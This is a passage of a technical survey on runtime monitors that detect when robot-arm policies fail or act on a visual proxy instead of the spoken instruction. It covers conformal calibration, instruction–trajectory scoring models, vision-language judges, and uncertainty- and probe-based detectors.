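Learn-then-Test met its false-alarm target every time it returned a threshold, but its false-alarm rate was far below the target, and it caught fewer failures early than max-conformal calibration did. The 35% detection requirement is also modest. Podolinsky and colleagues chose it because it was the highest level the method could certify in at least half of the runs. At a 10% false-alarm target, the method couldn't certify any of the detection levels they tried that often.

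The two bounds together also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real. At these settings the limit is 71%, but it depends on how often the robot fails, and well over half of the LIBERO-X rollouts were failures.

### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Any particular set may produce a threshold that is too low or too high, and the monitor keeps that threshold for as long as it runs. Max-conformal calibration met its target in 57% of runs, which is about what the theory predicts. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can create a false sense of safety.

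The size of this effect has an exact formula. For a given calibration set, let F be the false-alarm rate that the monitor would show over an unlimited number of new successes. If the scores have no ties, then Angelopoulos and Bates's result implies that F varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution,

F ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and these brackets mean rounding down. With 39 successes and a 5% target, this is Beta(2, 38). Its mean is exactly 5%, but F exceeds 5% in about 41% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% in about 9% of them. With 80 successes and a 20% target, close to the LIBERO-X set-up, F is at or below the target in about 54% of calibration sets. Agia gives the same explanation for results that didn't exactly satisfy the bound.

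More calibration data narrows the spread in the realised rate. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps the realised rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%. The LIBERO-X calibration sets had 66 to 90 successes each.

A designer with less data can choose a more cautious threshold. By the same formula, 80 successes are enough to keep F below 20% with at least 90% confidence if no more than 10 of them raise an alarm. Learn-then-Test gives this stronger kind of guarantee, that with at least 90% probability over the draw of the calibration set, every threshold it accepts meets both targets. Its limit of 6 false alarms is stricter because it also accounts for searching through many thresholds.

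### An average over tasks

The conformal bound is *marginal*: it averages over everything that varies between rollouts, including the task. A *conditional* guarantee would hold for each task separately. Suppose a robot's successes are spread evenly over ten tasks. If a monitor raises no false alarms on nine tasks but interrupts half of the successes on the tenth, its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, so it satisfies the bound.

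The tenth task might well be the one with the unusual instruction. If most calibration successes come from habitual tasks, the monitor may classify a rare rollout in which the robot correctly fetches the cup as anomalous. False alarms would then occur mainly when the robot correctly follows an instruction that goes against its habit.

The remedy Angelopoulos and Bates describe for known groups is to calibrate a separate threshold for each one. With tasks as the groups, that takes at least 19 successes per task at the 5% level. Podolinsky and colleagues' runs included at least 159 familiar tasks, so their calibration sets averaged fewer than one success per familiar task. A guarantee for every possible situation, rather than for a list of groups, is impossible in general without further assumptions.

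The guarantees on these averages also require the mix of tasks and conditions to stay the same after calibration. If the owner starts making different requests, even the marginal bound may fail.

### No promise about detection

Agia's thesis states that conformal calibration on successful runs bounds only the false-alarm rate. The thesis uses it for a monitor called STAC, which measures how far a policy's successive plans disagree. Agia argues that frequent false alarms would make a monitor impractical, and that bounding missed failures would require either recorded failures or assumptions about what failures look like. The bound applies to STAC alone, not to the full system, which adds a vision-language model as a second monitor. If each of two monitors has a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, a system that stops whenever either one raises an alarm could have a rate of up to 10%.

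A designer who has recorded examples of what the monitor should detect can apply the ranking argument to those examples instead. Given 39 wrong-task executions, the designer could set the threshold at their second-lowest score. A new, exchangeable wrong-task execution would then score below the threshold and be missed with a probability of at most 5%, though the false-alarm rate could be anything. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates this way, using demonstrations in which someone has marked every moment that a particular condition held. It bounds the chance of missing any such moment in a new demonstration.

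The guarantee depends on which examples are used for calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues' early detection rate pools every kind of failure. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot acted on the wrong object or control, according to the vision-language model's labels. A monitor could miss all of these and still meet the 35% requirement by catching a little over half of the others. To get a bound that applies to proxy failures, the designer would have to calibrate on wrong-object failures alone. If these were spread evenly, each calibration set would have about 34 to 44.

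### When the successes include proxies

When Angelopoulos and Bates apply conformal calibration to outlier detection, they assume that the calibration set contains only normal cases. Recorded successes may not meet this assumption if the aim is to catch a robot acting on a proxy, because in some of them the robot may have reached the right outcome without using the instruction.

Suppose a monitor gives a high score when removing the instruction barely changes the robot's planned motion. In 37 of 39 successful calibration rollouts, the robot used the instruction and scored below 0.4. In the other two, it relied on the scene's appearance and scored 0.85 and 0.9. The threshold is the 38th-smallest score, which is 0.85. If the owner later asks for the cup and the arm heads for the bowl with a score of 0.8, the monitor raises no alarm. Without those two rollouts, the threshold would have been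 below 0.4 and the monitor would have stopped the arm. A single proxy success would still have left the threshold below 0.4, because the second-highest score would have come from a rollout that used the instruction.

The bound causes this because, if a fraction p of recorded successes are proxy successes, a monitor that raises alarms on at most a fraction α of all successes can raise them on at most α/p of the proxy successes. With α at 5% and p at one half, that limit is 10%. If the robot's wrong-task executions produce the same scores as its proxy successes, the monitor can detect at most 10% of those executions too, however well the score identifies proxies.

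Existing monitors may well have this problem. *SAFE* and Ma and colleagues both calibrate on successes from LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, where the scene alone nearly determines which task the robot should do. A monitor with a threshold based on such successes may not raise an alarm when the robot ignores its instruction.

Successes that come from acting on a proxy have less effect on the threshold of a monitor that only compares the motion with the instruction. When the robot lifts the requested bowl, the motion matches the instruction whatever caused it, so these successes score low and don't raise the threshold. They raise it most for monitors that try to detect the cause of the motion from the policy's activations or its response to altered instructions.

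A designer could screen the calibration set by repeating each successful rollout with an instruction that names a different visible object, as Jiang and colleagues did in their tests, and keeping the success only if the robot switches to that object. This is fairly easy in simulation. On a real arm it at least doubles the number of rollouts, and a team that starts with 12 to 14 successes may have very few left. The false-alarm bound would then cover only successes in which the robot used the instruction. It would not limit how often the monitor interrupts a robot that was about to do the right thing by habit, and an owner who asked for the bowl and was about to get it would probably regard those interruptions as false alarms.

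## Can an outside model tell whether the motion matches the instruction?

The most direct way to catch a robot that lifts the bowl instead of the cup is to compare its motion with the request. An *instruction–trajectory score* measures how well a motion matches an instruction, without using a reference answer. The model that computes the score is separate from the policy and doesn't need its activations, so one model could in principle monitor many different robots. But the model has to connect words with motion correctly, which a policy acting on a proxy fails to do.

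### A score for walking directions

The idea comes from research on indoor navigation. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could follow computer-generated directions. Thirty-seven people made 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through photographed houses. On the same routes, they reached the goal in 75% of attempts with directions written by people, but in only 42% and 48% with directions from two generators. Most of the usual automatic measures, which compare a text with human-written reference texts, didn't track these outcomes, so Zhao and colleagues trained a model to compare the directions with the route itself.

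The model has two encoders, networks that each turn their input into a vector. One encodes the words of the instruction as h_w. The other encodes the route, a sequence of panoramic images and camera positions, as h_v. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

S = (h_w · h_v) / (‖h_w‖ ‖h_v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Two losses shape the vectors during training. The *contrastive loss* compares each instruction in a batch with every route in the batch. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of instruction i with route j, the loss for instruction i is

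−log [ exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an instruction scores 0.6 with its own route and 0.5 and 0.1 with two others. Its own route then has 73% of the total, and training pushes that share toward 100%. The model does the same calculation for each route against all the instructions.

The *focal loss* is computed on one pair at a time. The model converts the score S into a probability that the pair matches, σ(aS + b), where a and b are learned and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is −(1 − p)² log p. When p is 90%, the factor (1 − p)² reduces the ordinary penalty, −log p, to 1% of its value, so training concentrates on the difficult pairs.

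Random mismatches are mostly easy to spot, since another route usually shows different rooms, so Zhao and colleagues made harder ones. They edited instructions by changing "left" to "right", swapping "bedroom" and "bathroom", or dropping, repeating or reordering parts. They also edited routes by replacing one viewpoint with a nearby one, re-routing the middle of the path, or reversing the whole path.

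On the test routes, the final model separated good instructions from bad ones with an AUROC of 73.7%, where chance is 50%. An instruction counted as good if at least two of three people reached the goal with it. The model builds on a 2019 model by Huang and colleagues, which scored 52.3%.

Performance on artificial mismatches poorly predicted performance on real ones. A version of the model trained with the focal loss but not the contrastive loss distinguished original instructions from altered ones with AUROCs of 84% to 91%, depending on the alteration, but its AUROC on real good and bad instructions was only 59.2%. The finished model was slightly worse on the altered instructions, at 82% to 87%, but much better on the real ones. Someone who builds a robot monitor by swapping "cup" for "bowl" in recorded instructions could easily make the same mistake and test it only on more swaps.

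Zhao and colleagues also compared the score with how well people did on each instruction. They used Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ in the loss), which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 90% confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.17 over all instructions and 0.22 to 0.27 over the machine-written ones. Without ties, a value of 0.25 would mean the rankings agree on 62.5% of pairs. The score tracked human performance about as well as the average result of three trained navigation agents sent along the route.

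However, the score couldn't rank whole sources of instructions. Zhao and colleagues compared nine, including templates, different groups of human writers and deliberately corrupted texts. The interval for the correlation between the score and people's success rate ran from −0.17 to 0.50. They attribute this failure to differences in style between these sources and the training data.

The model was built to grade instructions, so using it to grade a robot's motion is an extension. The human trials took the route as correct and checked the instruction against it, and a robot monitor has to do the reverse. The extension is reasonable because the formula treats instruction and route alike, and the training altered both. Majumdar and colleagues had already used a related model in 2020 to re-rank candidate routes. But nobody in these trials walked a wrong route, so they didn't test whether the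 model can detect one. The model's vector also summarises a complete route, while a runtime monitor has only the part that the robot has completed so far.

### Scoring a robot's next move

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the two-encoder design to robot arms in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. Their verifier, CoVer, combines the current camera image and the instruction into one vector, using attention to pick out the parts of the image that the words refer to. A second encoder turns the robot's recent actions and a proposed action chunk into another vector. The score is again the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Because the action chunk is only proposed, CoVer can score a motion before the robot makes it.

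CoVer trains only on successful demonstrations, with a contrastive loss in both directions. The mismatches are the actions from other examples in the batch, up to 32,768 at a time. This avoids having to record failures, but the verifier could learn its own vision shortcut, a risk that Kwok and colleagues don't discuss. Most of the other actions come from different scenes, so the verifier can reject many of them because they don't fit the image, without using the instruction. It only has to tell "pick up the cup" from "pick up the bowl" in the same kitchen if the demonstrations happen to include both. Zhao and colleagues' swapped nouns guard against this shortcut, because the images stay the same and only the words change.

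At run time, a vision-language model first writes eight versions of the user's instruction. The policy proposes five action chunks for each version, and CoVer scores all 40 against the user's original wording. The system picks the version with the highest average score, then that version's highest-scoring chunk. Kwok and colleagues tested this method in simulation with deliberately awkward instructions and compared it with retraining the policy on reworded instructions.

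| System | Success on four familiar tasks | Success on three tasks with new objects and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 retrained on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Retrained π0 with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

CoVer alone beats retraining alone by about 13 points on the familiar tasks. The 22-point gain in the paper's abstract matches the difference between the third and last rows, so it includes the benefit of retraining. On two real-robot tasks, CoVer raised success by 30 and 60 points over the retrained policy.

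One of the simulated tasks is similar to the cup and bowl example. The instruction used the phrase "energy can" for a blue Red Bull can, but policies often take a red Coca-Cola can instead. π0 succeeded in 6% of attempts, the retrained policy in 29%, and π0 with CoVer in 51%. Five of the eight rewordings described the can as blue, which probably made the task easier for the policy. CoVer's choices evidently helped, but success rates don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right can and how much from handling it better.

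A verifier can also make performance worse when it scores actions from a policy it wasn't trained on. Kwok and colleagues tested RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier trained on preferences between OpenVLA's actions, on proposals from π0. Success on the familiar tasks fell from 41.5% to 7.5%. They suspect that π0 moves too differently from OpenVLA, and that scoring single steps broke up π0's action chunks. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when the style of the instructions changed.

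### Choosing the best candidate is not an alarm

Suppose all 40 candidates reach for the bowl, and their scores for "pick up the cup" lie between 0.08 and 0.12. The system carries out the one that scores 0.12. It would make the same choice if every score were 0.5 higher, because adding a constant doesn't change which candidate scores highest. But an alarm has to go off when even the best candidate is bad, so it depends on how high the scores are.

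The contrastive loss has the same limitation. If every score in a batch rose by 0.1, each match would keep the same share of the total and the loss would not change. CoVer therefore learns which pairs match better than others, but not what score counts as a match. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the learned a and b determine that score, at least for the training data. To use CoVer as an alarm, a designer would need to set a threshold using recorded rollouts, for example by conformal calibration.

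Sampling more candidates helps only if at least one is right. If each candidate had an independent 1% chance of heading for the cup, there would still be a 67% chance that all 40 headed for the bowl. Candidates from one policy tend to resemble each other, which raises that chance. Rewording the instruction makes the candidates more varied, and Kwok and colleagues found that it brings the closest candidate nearer to the demonstrated action than repeated sampling does. But a policy that mostly ignores its instruction, which is the kind that most needs a monitor, will gain little from new wording.

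The closest thing to a test of CoVer as an alarm is an experiment in which it had to distinguish demonstrated actions from randomly sampled ones. Kwok and colleagues report a recall of 0.780, so it rejected 22% of the correct actions. Its precision was 0.765, which means it accepted about 24% of the random actions if the two kinds were equally common. A random action is usually a much more obvious error than reaching for the bowl beside the cup. An alarm that fired on every rejected action chunk would interrupt nearly every successful rollout, so a monitor would have to combine scores over time.

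An outside model may be able to tell whether the motion matches the instruction. In the example curves that Kwok and colleagues plot, CoVer's score for a successful rollout peaks as the gripper approaches the object and again near the end, while its score for a failed rollout declines steadily. They suggest using CoVer as a runtime monitor but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Monitoring would at least be fast. Generating and scoring 16 candidates takes 453 milliseconds with π0.5, nearly all of it spent on the policy, but scoring a single proposed chunk adds only 7 milliseconds to the policy's own 56. It is harder to know whether the score declines when a robot competently does the wrong task, since the curves don't distinguish that from fumbling.

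### Vision-language models as judges

Instead of training a scoring model, an engineer can show a general vision-language model the instruction and a video and ask whether the robot succeeded. Researchers already use the model's answers to provide training rewards, filter data and decide whether to retry a task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these answers are.

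The dataset contains 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and uses each source's outcome labels. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures happened naturally, while a policy or a person was controlling the arm. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or edited the data. Thirteen models judged each attempt from the finished recording. Six were general vision-language models, two were models for robotics, and five were specialised failure detectors. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which is 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer.

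The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The best specialised detector, Guardian, averaged 0.63. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian on robot failures. The table gives results for four of the sources and the average over the 13 that contain both successes and failures.

| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged errors of grasp, position or orientation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
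| Wrong object, or wrong state or placement | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Arms operated by people, many kinds of task | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Assembly with close contact between parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Average over 13 sources | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Performance depended heavily on what the camera could show. Images are usually enough to judge success when the task is to move an object from one place to another, but the evidence that a peg is fully seated or that the gripper has a firm hold may be a few dozen pixels. No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks, and the average across models was 0.52. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might have helped, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and text.

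General ability seems to matter more than training on robot failures. Among three Qwen3-VL models, the average score rose with size from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.69, so a score of 0.77 will probably be beaten soon. All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were built from, although for two the difference was under half a point. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. In the new test, it answered "failure" for all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes from its own source. About 80% of the recordings in its original test were failures, so it could nearly reach the published figure by almost always answering "failure".

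The strong general models tend to err the other way, missing failures more often than they raise false alarms. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma 4 31B's written reasoning and found that the model often identified the doubtful point but still labelled the attempt a success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. All 30 examples in one data source were staged failures, and Gemini caught 40% of them in the main test and 57% in a second run with more deterministic settings.

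Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make the answers more accurate. Gemma averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning on wrong answers and 1,464 on right ones, though this may only be because hard cases prompt longer reasoning. A majority vote of the three best models raised the score from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome helped about as much, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

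### Do the judges catch the wrong object?

FailBench's most encouraging finding for a monitor that looks for proxies is also its least certain. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed the models' errors by hand and found that the models mostly caught failures in which the robot handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed physical failures, such as a slipped grasp or a gripper that closed on nothing. If this holds, judges of this kind would complement monitors that look for clumsy motion well, because their strengths are opposite.

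The pattern is plausible because a vision-language model can recognise a bowl in a gripper much more easily than it can tell whether the gripper has a firm hold. But the inspection followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and relied mostly on Gemma. Navasardyan and colleagues say it doesn't support a statistical claim.

Their own scores give it only mixed support. The source with the highest scores contains only physical failures, which were staged and so may have been easy to see. The source in the table's second row bears most directly on proxies. It contains 50 successes, 25 wrong-object failures and 25 failures of state or placement, from recordings that Pacaud and colleagues had prepared. They created mismatches from real demonstrations by keeping the images and changing the instruction, for instance to name another visible object. The result looks much like wrong-task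 execution, in which the robot competently does something other than what it was asked to do.

Gemini scored 0.79 on this source, Gemma 0.71 and GPT-4o 0.57. The models saw only one image from before the motion and one from after. The scores pool the two kinds of failure, so the models could have caught every wrong-object case and missed many of the others. Still, the problem does not look solved when GPT-4o is so close to chance. Cropping, which helped on most sources, lowered Gemini's score here from 0.78 to 0.74, though only 14 of the 100 verdicts changed.

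Guardian scored 0.85 on this source, while its base model scored 0.56, which shows that training on altered instructions helps a model detect more alterations of the same kind. But on the 11 sources that Pacaud and colleagues had not prepared, Guardian averaged 0.596, below its base model's 0.639. Zhao and colleagues' route model had shown the same weakness. Its skill at spotting artificial mismatches did not carry over to natural ones.

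A perfect judge of outcomes would still pass a robot that fetched the requested bowl out of habit, because the recording matches the instruction. And FailBench tests verdicts on finished recordings, so a judge could flag a robot that switched the stove on by mistake only after it had done so.

### Verdicts while the robot is still working

Guardian can detect a failure sooner. Pacaud and colleagues attached it to a robot whose software first divides a task into subtasks. Guardian checks the plan before the robot moves, and after each subtask it compares before-and-after images with the subtask's description. If "grasp the cup" ends with the bowl in the gripper, the robot can put the bowl down before carrying it anywhere. When Guardian detects a failure, it sends the planner a written explanation, and the robot may try up to three times.

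On one high-end graphics processor, a check without written reasoning takes 0.68 seconds and is 81% accurate on subtasks. With written reasoning, it takes 4.3 seconds and is 83% accurate. Both are fast enough to use between subtasks but too slow to steer a moving arm. A policy such as π0.5, which goes straight from the instruction to the motion, would also need a way to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins.

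In simulation, Guardian raised average success on ten unfamiliar tasks from 45% to 54%. The base model, without training on robot failures, reached 49%. Pacaud and colleagues also ran each of three tasks on a real arm 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times with a person moving an object or swapping it for a wrong one partway through. The totals across the three tasks are as follows.

| Verifier | Normal conditions | Objects moved or exchanged |
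|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Base model without training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The large gain in the right-hand column is the best evidence here that an outside judge can help a working robot recover when the scene no longer fits its plan. The gain doesn't measure detection, because the totals combine correct alarms with successful retries, and a person's interference, not a habit, caused the robot's original mistake in these trials. A weak judge can also make things worse. In the left-hand column, the robot had six fewer successes under normal conditions when the untrained base model was the judge, which Pacaud and colleagues attribute to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure.

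*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that is fast enough to run throughout the motion. Its detector turns the current camera images into a compact vector and estimates the risk of failure from it. A predictor uses that vector and the policy's latest proposed action chunk to estimate what the vector will be after the robot acts, then passes the result to the same risk estimator. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk crosses its threshold. In tests with π0.5, the detector took 9.7 milliseconds, and the predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed.

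Over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, ReAP had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80. Its average time to the first alarm on failed rollouts was 0.405 of the rollout's length. Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as 1 in this average, so the alarms for failures it caught came earlier on average. On three real-robot tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Early alarms are of little use without good balanced accuracy. Diff-DAgger, a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty, had an average time to first alarm of 0.163 on π0's long household tasks, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, barely better than chance.

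ReAP is fast but has a serious limitation for catching proxies. Liu and colleagues describe its inputs as camera images and proposed actions, with no mention of the instruction. It learns to recognize failure from rollouts labeled only as successes or failures. Half of its simulated tests use LIBERO's long tasks, where the scene nearly determines the task. If lifting the bowl used to count as success in a particular kitchen, ReAP would probably rate a smooth lift there as safe, whatever the owner had asked for. The training target also assigns low risk to early frames. A frame from a tenth of the way through a failed rollout gets a target risk of 0.1, even if the arm is already moving toward the wrong object.

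Predicting the outcome first and then comparing it with the instruction would combine the advantages of both approaches. Liu and colleagues mention two systems that come close to doing this. FOREWARN predicts the results of several candidate actions and has a vision-language model evaluate them, but it uses the evaluations to steer the policy toward one of them, so it may still choose the best of several wrong actions. *Do What You Say* checks predicted results against the policy's own written reasoning, so a robot reaching for the bowl will pass if that reasoning already names the bowl.

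## Does a robot's own uncertainty rise when it does the wrong task?

Many monitors look for signs of failure in the policy's own plans and activations, because reading these usually takes far less computation than querying a separate vision-language model. They have some success detecting when a robot drops something or gets stuck. There is much less reason to expect them to detect the error when a robot smoothly lifts the bowl after its owner asked for the cup.

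### Signals that need no recorded failures

Policies such as π0 start each plan from random noise, so running the policy twice on the same images gives two different plans. FIPER, a monitor that Römer and colleagues published in 2025, samples many plans, groups similar actions into cells and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in cell c. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is 0. If eight go left and two go right, it is 0.72 bits. FIPER combines this with a test for unfamiliar observations.

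Plans can also spread out because the robot has several good options. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a real arm that had to stack any one of five cups in another, and scored each monitor by the area under its precision–recall curve. This area is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all detection rates. With π0.5, FIPER's entropy scored 0.41, while random alarms would score about 0.31, the share of rollouts that failed.

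Other monitors compare successive plans. If a policy plans 50 steps and executes 10 before replanning, the new plan overlaps the old one by 40 steps. STAC, part of Agia's Sentinel system, samples many plans each time the policy replans and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets over the overlap. *SAFE* tested STAC with 10 samples instead of the original 256, on tasks that were not used to train the trained monitors in its comparison. The AUROC was 0.85 with π0-FAST but 0.48 with π0, about the same as guessing. π0-FAST mostly failed through unstable actions that carried the arm out of view, the kind of failure a consistency test is designed to catch.

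Seligmann and colleagues use a version that takes less computation because it needs only one plan at a time. It divides the average gap between the old and new plans by the distance the new plan covers, so a 2 cm gap counts for more in a careful 4 cm movement than in a 20 cm sweep. The monitor then smooths the score by giving 90% of the weight to the previous score and 10% to the new ratio.

A third approach, used by Diff-DAgger, is to add random noise to the plan the policy has just produced and measure how accurately the network can remove it. The network should do this well for motions that resemble its training data and badly for unfamiliar ones. The method has to repeat the test with many noise samples, and Seligmann and colleagues found it too slow to run in real time with 32.

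Novelty scores measure how far the robot's current situation is from the training data. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 comparison of monitors by Xu and colleagues, got its best results from two methods of this kind. One trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on familiar data and uses the imitation error as the score, since the error tends to grow on unfamiliar data. The other, logpZO, learns to turn familiar data into ordinary random noise, while unfamiliar data comes out as noise of an unusual size. When *SAFE* adapted logpZO to the internal activations of VLAs, its average AUROC was 0.80 on seen tasks and 0.71 on unseen ones.

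Seligmann and colleagues need no extra network for their novelty score. They record the policy's last-layer activations, f, over its fine-tuning data and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. The score for a new situation is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

which counts a deviation more heavily if the activations rarely vary in that direction. If one activation usually varies by about 0.1, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the score. If it usually varies by 1, the same deviation adds only 0.09. The calculation is separate for each step of the plan, and the monitor uses the largest result. Their full monitor, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either the novelty score or the plan mismatch crosses its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan. On the cup-stacking task, it scored 0.63 with π0.5, compared with 0.41 for FIPER's entropy.

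### Probes that learn from failures

*SAFE* trains a small network, called a *probe*, on rollouts that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. At each planning step, the probe takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions, and combines them into one vector. One version of the probe scores each vector separately and adds up the scores. The other uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Both versions have one or two layers, train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond per plan.

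*SAFE* collected 500 rollouts on LIBERO-10 for each of three policies. It held out three of the ten tasks to test the probe on unseen tasks, and trained on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven. It also collected 100 rollouts on each of eight tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the scenes of real robot datasets. On a real Franka arm, it collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three of the tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over several random choices of held-out tasks.

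| Policy and tasks | Running total, seen | Running total, unseen | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Across the four simulated settings, the running-total version averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best simple distance measure on the same activations averaged 0.74, and the spread of ten sampled plans averaged 0.71.

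The most direct measures of confidence performed worst. OpenVLA and π0-FAST choose actions as a series of tokens, each with a probability that a monitor can read as the policy's confidence. *SAFE* tested four measures based on these probabilities, and their average AUROCs on unseen tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. Even ordinary failures were hard to predict from the probabilities a policy assigned to its own actions.

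"Unseen" here means unseen by the probe. The LIBERO policies had already trained on all ten tasks, so these results don't show how the probe behaves when an instruction is new to the policy. The real-robot results are a harder test, because the policy had no extra training on those tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the real failures were too varied to share a common pattern. Its false-alarm rate on unseen tasks also exceeded the target in three of the five settings.

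The probe may also detect difficult situations rather than mistakes. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, in one split of the data, it had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done much wrong. This early warning could be useful, but it can't have been triggered by the robot approaching the wrong object.

*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, even when the robot was still doing well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* avoids this with a training loss that compares only the highest scores, pushing the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest in each successful one. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in score within a failed rollout and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for *SAFE*'s running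 total.

In FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues reduce the need for human labels. They train a probe on approximate labels computed from the policy's actions, based on how much successive plans differ and how large the planned movements are. People then add moment-by-moment labels to the rollouts on which the probe is least certain. Ma and colleagues report better detection of failures and their onset for all three policies they tested.

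### A confident policy can ignore its instruction

Suppose the bowl and the cup are both on the table, and the policy lifts the bowl with probability 0.98 and the cup with probability 0.02, whichever one its owner names. The entropy of its choice is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

for both requests. The robot is almost always right when its owner says "bowl" and almost always wrong when its owner says "cup", but its uncertainty is the same. Its choice also carries no information about the instruction, because someone who saw only the motion could not tell which object the owner had named.

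The next table compares this policy with three others. The last column shows the mutual information between instruction and action, assuming the owner names each object half the time.

| Policy | Chance of lifting the bowl when asked for the bowl | Chance of lifting the bowl when asked for the cup | Entropy for either request | Information about the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours the bowl | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
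| Follows the instruction | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Swaps the two objects | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An entropy monitor can't distinguish the first three policies, although one is nearly always right, one is nearly always wrong and one is right half the time. The two quantities are separate parts of a sum:

H(a | v) = H(a | v, ℓ) + I(ℓ; a | v)

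FIPER's entropy estimates the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known, which is the first term on the right. This uncertainty can be low even when the second term, the information from the instruction, is zero. Conformal calibration can't fix this, because no threshold can separate rollouts with the same scores.

The argument also applies to the other signals, though less strictly. Successive plans will agree if they all lead to the bowl. Diff-DAgger's network should easily remove noise from a plan to lift the bowl, because that motion was the most common one in its training data from this kitchen. The camera images also resemble those in the training data.

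Uncertainty does rise when the instruction and the scene favor different actions with similar strength. If the request for the cup lowered the chance of lifting the bowl from 0.98 to 0.70, the entropy would increase from 0.14 to 0.88 bits, and a monitor might well detect the change. These monitors are therefore more likely to catch weak proxies than strong ones. They would also interrupt many of the 30% of attempts in which this policy was about to lift the cup as asked, because the entropy at the moment of choice is the same whichever object the robot then takes.

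Any rise in uncertainty may also be brief, because once the arm is close to the bowl, nearly every sampled plan will probably finish the grasp. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their score, so a sudden increase in the mismatch between plans must last seven planning steps before the score rises halfway to its new level. The smoothing prevents false alarms when a robot briefly changes its plan, but it could also hide the only moment when the sampled plans were split between the cup and the bowl.

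### Could an unusual request look unfamiliar?

A novelty score may have an advantage because it can use activations computed from the instruction as well as the images. In a kitchen where every demonstration involved the bowl, "pick up the cup" might produce unfamiliar activations even if the instruction had no effect on the motion. Seligmann and colleagues point out that the last layer's activations can contain differences that the policy discards when it computes the action. A monitor that reads these activations could therefore detect an instruction that the policy had processed but not followed.

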